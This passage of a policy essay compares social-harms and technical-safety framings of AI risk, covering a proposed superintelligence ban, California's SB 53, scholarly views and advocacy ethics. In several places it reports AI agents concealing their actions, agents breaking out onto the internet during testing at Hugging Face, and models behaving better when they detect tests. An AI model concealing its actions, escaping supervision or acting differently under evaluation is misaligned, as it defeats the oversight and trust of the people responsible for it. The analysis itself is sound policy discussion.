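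The definition would be difficult to apply. It covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some existing models qualify, while a company could reply that its model still fails at things a child can do. The bill also prohibits systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive humans. In July, OpenAI's agents concealed what they were doing, so this provision could cover existing systems.

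The Sanders-Casar bill to ban artificial superintelligence rests mostly on the technical-safety framing, but the people it blames come from the social-harms framing. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says the aim is to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Sanders had already combined the two framings in March, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed halting data centre construction until AI no longer threatened working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity", according to WRE News' *Sanders and AOC Seek Moratorium on AI Data Center Construction* (2026).

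Cappelletti (2026) says in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the September bill "faces long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of AI companies supported it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised Sanders and Casar but wanted "a more measured approach". If even some allies hesitate, the severity of the remedy is probably reducing support for the bill among people who already accept the framing.

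### Framing or events?

Many of these measures followed events that politicians could see. The jump in local officials' support for regulation, Europe's rules on general-purpose models and the Bletchley summit all came after ChatGPT. California's chatbot law came after the deaths of teenagers. Sanders cited the Hugging Face break-in when he first announced his bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

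Events alone can't explain how policymakers respond, because California passed SB 53 before any comparable loss of control had happened. The same event can also lead to different remedies. On the day that Sanders and Casar announced their ban, two other members of Congress, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act. Common Dreams reports that the bill would have a government agency publish nonbinding guidelines for using AI agents safely. Trump, who had heard about the same break-in, got executives to sign voluntary standards and continued to describe AI development as a race.

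An event seems to put a subject on policymakers' agenda, and the framing then affects which remedies look natural to them, though how much of a remedy passes depends on the votes.

Laws also tend to fit the events their drafters imagined. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI would not have had to report it as a loss of control.

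## Can one message carry both concerns, and should it?

Sanders and Casar put both framings into one bill, but politicians can do that without explaining what lost jobs have to do with human extinction. Several researchers and campaigners have tried to find the connection. Some say social harms could add up to a catastrophe, and others say both dangers come from concentrated power or from bad engineering. Each explanation leaves out something that one side cares about, and agreement on particular demands has held up better.

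### Many small harms, one collapse

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh thinks AI could destroy civilisation without any machine taking over. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligence causes suddenly, with an "accumulative" one, which has four steps:

1. Different AI systems cause local damage, such as fraud, lost jobs or false news.
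2. The damage spreads through the links between the economy, politics and the armed forces.
3. The problems make each other worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance.
4. Society loses so much of its ability to correct itself that a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake media have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash. People no longer trust official information, and they riot. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into war.

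The argument depends on damage accumulating faster than it is repaired. Suppose a society starts with 100 units of capacity to absorb shocks. If AI's harms remove 6 units a year and repairs restore only 4, 60 units remain after 20 years, and a blackout that removes 70 destroys the society. If repairs restore all 6, the society survives the same blackout. Kasirzadeh doesn't estimate either rate and leaves finding the thresholds to later research.

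One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that shocks spread quickly, but it is poor evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most economies recovered within a few years. Another objection is that nobody could predict such a complicated process. She replies that its complexity is a reason to monitor it for early warning signs. That would be more convincing if she said which signs would show that society was coping.

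The hypothesis gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about surveillance and unemployment, but it offers less to people who already cared about them. Her scenario relies heavily on cyberattacks and engineered diseases, which safety researchers already study, and she accepts that some social harms could never contribute to a collapse. The wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, for example, was an injustice whether or not it made a collapse more likely.

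Kasirzadeh's practical advice doesn't depend on her scenario. She recommends central, international control of the most advanced AI, as with nuclear weapons, combined with a network of regulators who each watch one sector and share what they find.

### Power as the common cause

Some people who fear extinction from AI have adopted the argument that corporate power is the root of the problem. They argue that a few companies impose risks on everyone else without asking, and that this is wrong whether the product is a crude text generator or almost a superintelligence. The message has a clear culprit and doesn't depend on a forecast. It also appeals to both the left and the right, who already distrust large technology companies.

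But the companies may be dangerous partly because none has enough power to stop the others. Each says that if it slowed down alone, its rivals would carry on. Breaking one company into three would weaken its hold over customers and workers, but could also add two competitors to the race. A single public laboratory would end the race within a country, yet its engineers could still lose control of what they built. In the less deadly ending of *AI 2027*, a handful of people control the most powerful systems. Someone who mainly fears extinction might accept that ending, while someone who mainly fears concentrated power would consider it a disaster.

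### Safety as ordinary engineering

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, want people to think of AI safety like airplane safety, as something they can support without believing that humanity faces extinction. They worry that linking the field to extinction excludes researchers with other motives and misleads the public about what the field does. The link may also make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general.

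One review sorted 383 research papers by the risk they addressed. The largest group was about noisy or unusual data, such as a blurred photograph that a program might misread. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour and included the papers on existential risk. However, the search ended in November 2023 and left out online forums and most papers that hadn't been peer-reviewed, where much of the work on existential risk appears. The review shows that there is plenty of ordinary safety research, but not how large a share of the field it makes up.

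Roytburg and Miller point to similar common ground between ethics researchers who want companies to explain automated decisions and safety researchers who study how models work internally. Both groups are trying to understand systems that are hard to interpret.

Reliability alone is too narrow a goal, because a reliable system can still do harm, as accurate face recognition would in a police state. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) recommends applying system safety to AI, a broader engineering approach that examines the organisation running a machine as well as the machine. This approach suits the Hugging Face break-in well, because an investigator would treat the agents' behaviour, the weak isolation and the staff who let the test continue as parts of the same failure.

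Even this approach doesn't settle whether the police should have face recognition at all. It also may not reassure people who fear extinction. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes, but nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Tests of an AI system may also be less reliable than tests of an aircraft wing, because the system may behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

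### A coalition without a theory

The Future of Life Institute has tried to unite people behind a list of demands without asking them to agree on a cause. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles, including a ban on superintelligence, an off-switch for powerful systems, protection for children and legal liability for developers. The declaration's website displays the logos of the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development.

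Signatories only have to agree with "the spirit" of the principles, and the declaration never mentions extinction or discrimination. It opposes monopolies but doesn't say whether companies should be free to release open models, which anyone can download and modify. These omissions probably made the declaration easier to sign, since racial bias is a partisan issue in the United States and people disagree widely about extinction.

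Several hundred people attended the institute's "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington on 15 September 2026. Bernie Sanders warned that AI could eliminate tens of millions of jobs. He wanted Donald Trump to negotiate a treaty with China's president, Xi Jinping, to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) reports that Steve Bannon preferred action by the president because Congress would take too long. Senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause the next day.

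According to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026), Bannon also wanted to "quarantine" AI technology from the Chinese Communist Party. He and Sanders both attacked the power of the technology industry, but their disagreement about China affects the coalition's most ambitious demand, a worldwide ban on superintelligence. The ban needs China's cooperation, which would be harder to get if the United States were cutting China off. The coalition can press Congress to act without resolving this disagreement, but it can't write a treaty for the ban until it does.

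### Rejecting the catastrophe premise

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is likely to become an uncontrollable superintelligence. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect AI to change the economy over decades, however quickly the models improve.

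They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could find out whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. By contrast, more observations are much less likely to settle the chance of a nuclear war.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt a catastrophe mainly because organisations don't give important powers to a system until it has proved itself in less important work. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as fast as possible and it stole them, its owner would shut it down long before it could run a factory. The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this argument, because OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without anyone giving them access. But the incident supports another of their claims, that the best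 defences are outside the model, since Hugging Face's own security team stopped the intrusion.

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that such defences may not last. It predicts that within two to ten years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, which would make today's judgements about what AI can't do irrelevant. The two groups disagree mainly about this forecast.

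Narayanan and Kapoor still want governments to prepare for being wrong. They favour resilience, which means limiting the damage from whatever happens, through measures such as better cyber defences and whistleblower protection. They agree with Kasirzadeh that slow social damage deserves more attention, but think it is unlikely to be existential. In their September 2026 essay *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published after the break-in, they propose a middle ground between cybersecurity specialists and the AI safety community.

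### Where the demands agree and where they conflict

People can agree on a policy without agreeing on the danger. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and others, 2025), the two normal-technology writers and several *AI 2027* writers jointly recommend openness from developers, independent audits and keeping AI from controlling critical systems on its own. Openness and audits would produce information that would help show which group is right.

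| Demand | Social-harms view | Technical-safety view | Likely conflict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Shows whom AI has hurt | Gives early warning of failures of control | Whether to count near misses, and whether the public can file reports |
| Liability | Compensates victims | Makes recklessness expensive | Nobody could sue after an extinction, so some want limits in advance |
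| Independent testing | Finds bias and harm to users | Finds dangerous abilities and deception | Which systems to test, and when |
| Bans | Stop abusive uses, such as some surveillance | Stop the development of superintelligence | Whether to ban a use or a level of ability |
| Open models | Reduce dependence on a few companies | Nobody can recall a dangerous one | Whether to allow them at all |

A shared call for independent testing can cover different demands. The Pro-Human declaration says that chatbots, like drugs, must be tested before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. It also says that highly autonomous systems need independent review before anyone develops them.

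A law based on the first version would cover any chatbot the public can use, including small and cheap ones. Child psychologists might write conversations that imitate vulnerable teenagers and count the dangerous replies. If a chatbot gives such a reply in one conversation out of 10,000, testers need about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which is expensive but possible.

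The second version would apply to a few companies with very capable models. Security specialists would look for hacking skills and attempts to escape supervision. More tests might not help if the model recognised them, so the specialists would also need to see its training records and internal workings. They would have to start before release, because a law covering only released products might have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during OpenAI's own testing.

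One law could include both versions, with the same agency and the same penalties for lying to it. The conflict would come when the agency assigned its staff. Suppose it had 50 inspectors. It could put ten in each of the five leading AI companies, or assign one to every 100 of the 5,000 employers that use hiring software. A coalition that had campaigned for the law together could easily split over that choice. Separate budgets for the two jobs would help, and the coalition's members could agree on them before the law passed.

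More funding can't resolve the dispute about open models, because a model is either available to download or it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would reduce competition and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws. People who fear superintelligence want fewer developers because a government can monitor five companies more easily than 5,000. Legislators can only delay the choice or set a threshold above which models can't be released openly.

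### May an advocate lead with jobs if she fears extinction?

Messages about jobs and children did best in the test of 18 messages, so an advocate who mainly fears extinction has a practical reason to lead with them. She can do this honestly if she is worried about those harms too. Most people have several reasons for what they want, and it is normal to choose the one that matters most to the listener. The dial tests showed that some policies, such as government testing, don't need the extinction argument.

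The Future of Life Institute did something like this when it launched the declaration, warning of lost jobs and of extraordinary power for "a handful of billionaires and their machines". The institute didn't hide what it wanted, since the ban on superintelligence is in the declaration. But a teacher who read only the declaration would not learn that many supporters of the ban think superintelligence could kill her.

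The Machine Intelligence Research Institute takes the opposite approach. In its 2024 communications strategy, it said it wanted to persuade the major powers to stop developing the most advanced AI. It argued that lawmakers would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned, smarter-than-human systems would kill everyone, including their own children.

The best argument for this approach is that campaigns tend to win policies that address the concerns they raise. A campaign about lost jobs may win retraining schemes, one about children may win age limits for chatbots, and one about water may win a data centre that uses less of it, as in Tucson. An advocate who fears superintelligence could win all three campaigns without slowing its development.

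Leaving out the main reason can also create opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor say that many of the scholars who opposed California's 2024 safety bill thought the government was exceeding its authority, because the arguments for the bill were unconvincing to anyone who didn't share "the bill's unstated premises". They are reporting an impression, not survey results. Stating the premises might have created even more opponents, but it would also have let people examine the evidence for them.

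Advocates can lose the public's trust whether they hide their fear of extinction or talk about it openly. If a journalist revealed that the organisers of a child-safety campaign mainly feared extinction, parents might start to doubt what the campaign had told them about chatbots, even if it was all true. None of the message tests measured how people react to such a discovery. An advocate who talks openly about extinction runs a different risk. Phillips warns that false alarms make people less likely to respond to a real danger. She can reduce this risk by giving her actual estimate and saying what would change her mind. If she thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, saying "AI will kill us all" also misleads people about what she believes.

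It therefore seems fair for an advocate to choose which concern comes first, provided she believes what she says about it and it is a good enough reason for what she is asking people to support. Protecting children is a good enough reason to test chatbots, so she doesn't need to mention extinction. It isn't a good enough reason for a worldwide ban on superintelligence, so if she wants people to support one, she should tell them why she does. A campaigner fails the same standard if he thinks the extinction forecasts are fantasy but repeats them because frightened voters are easier to turn against technology companies.
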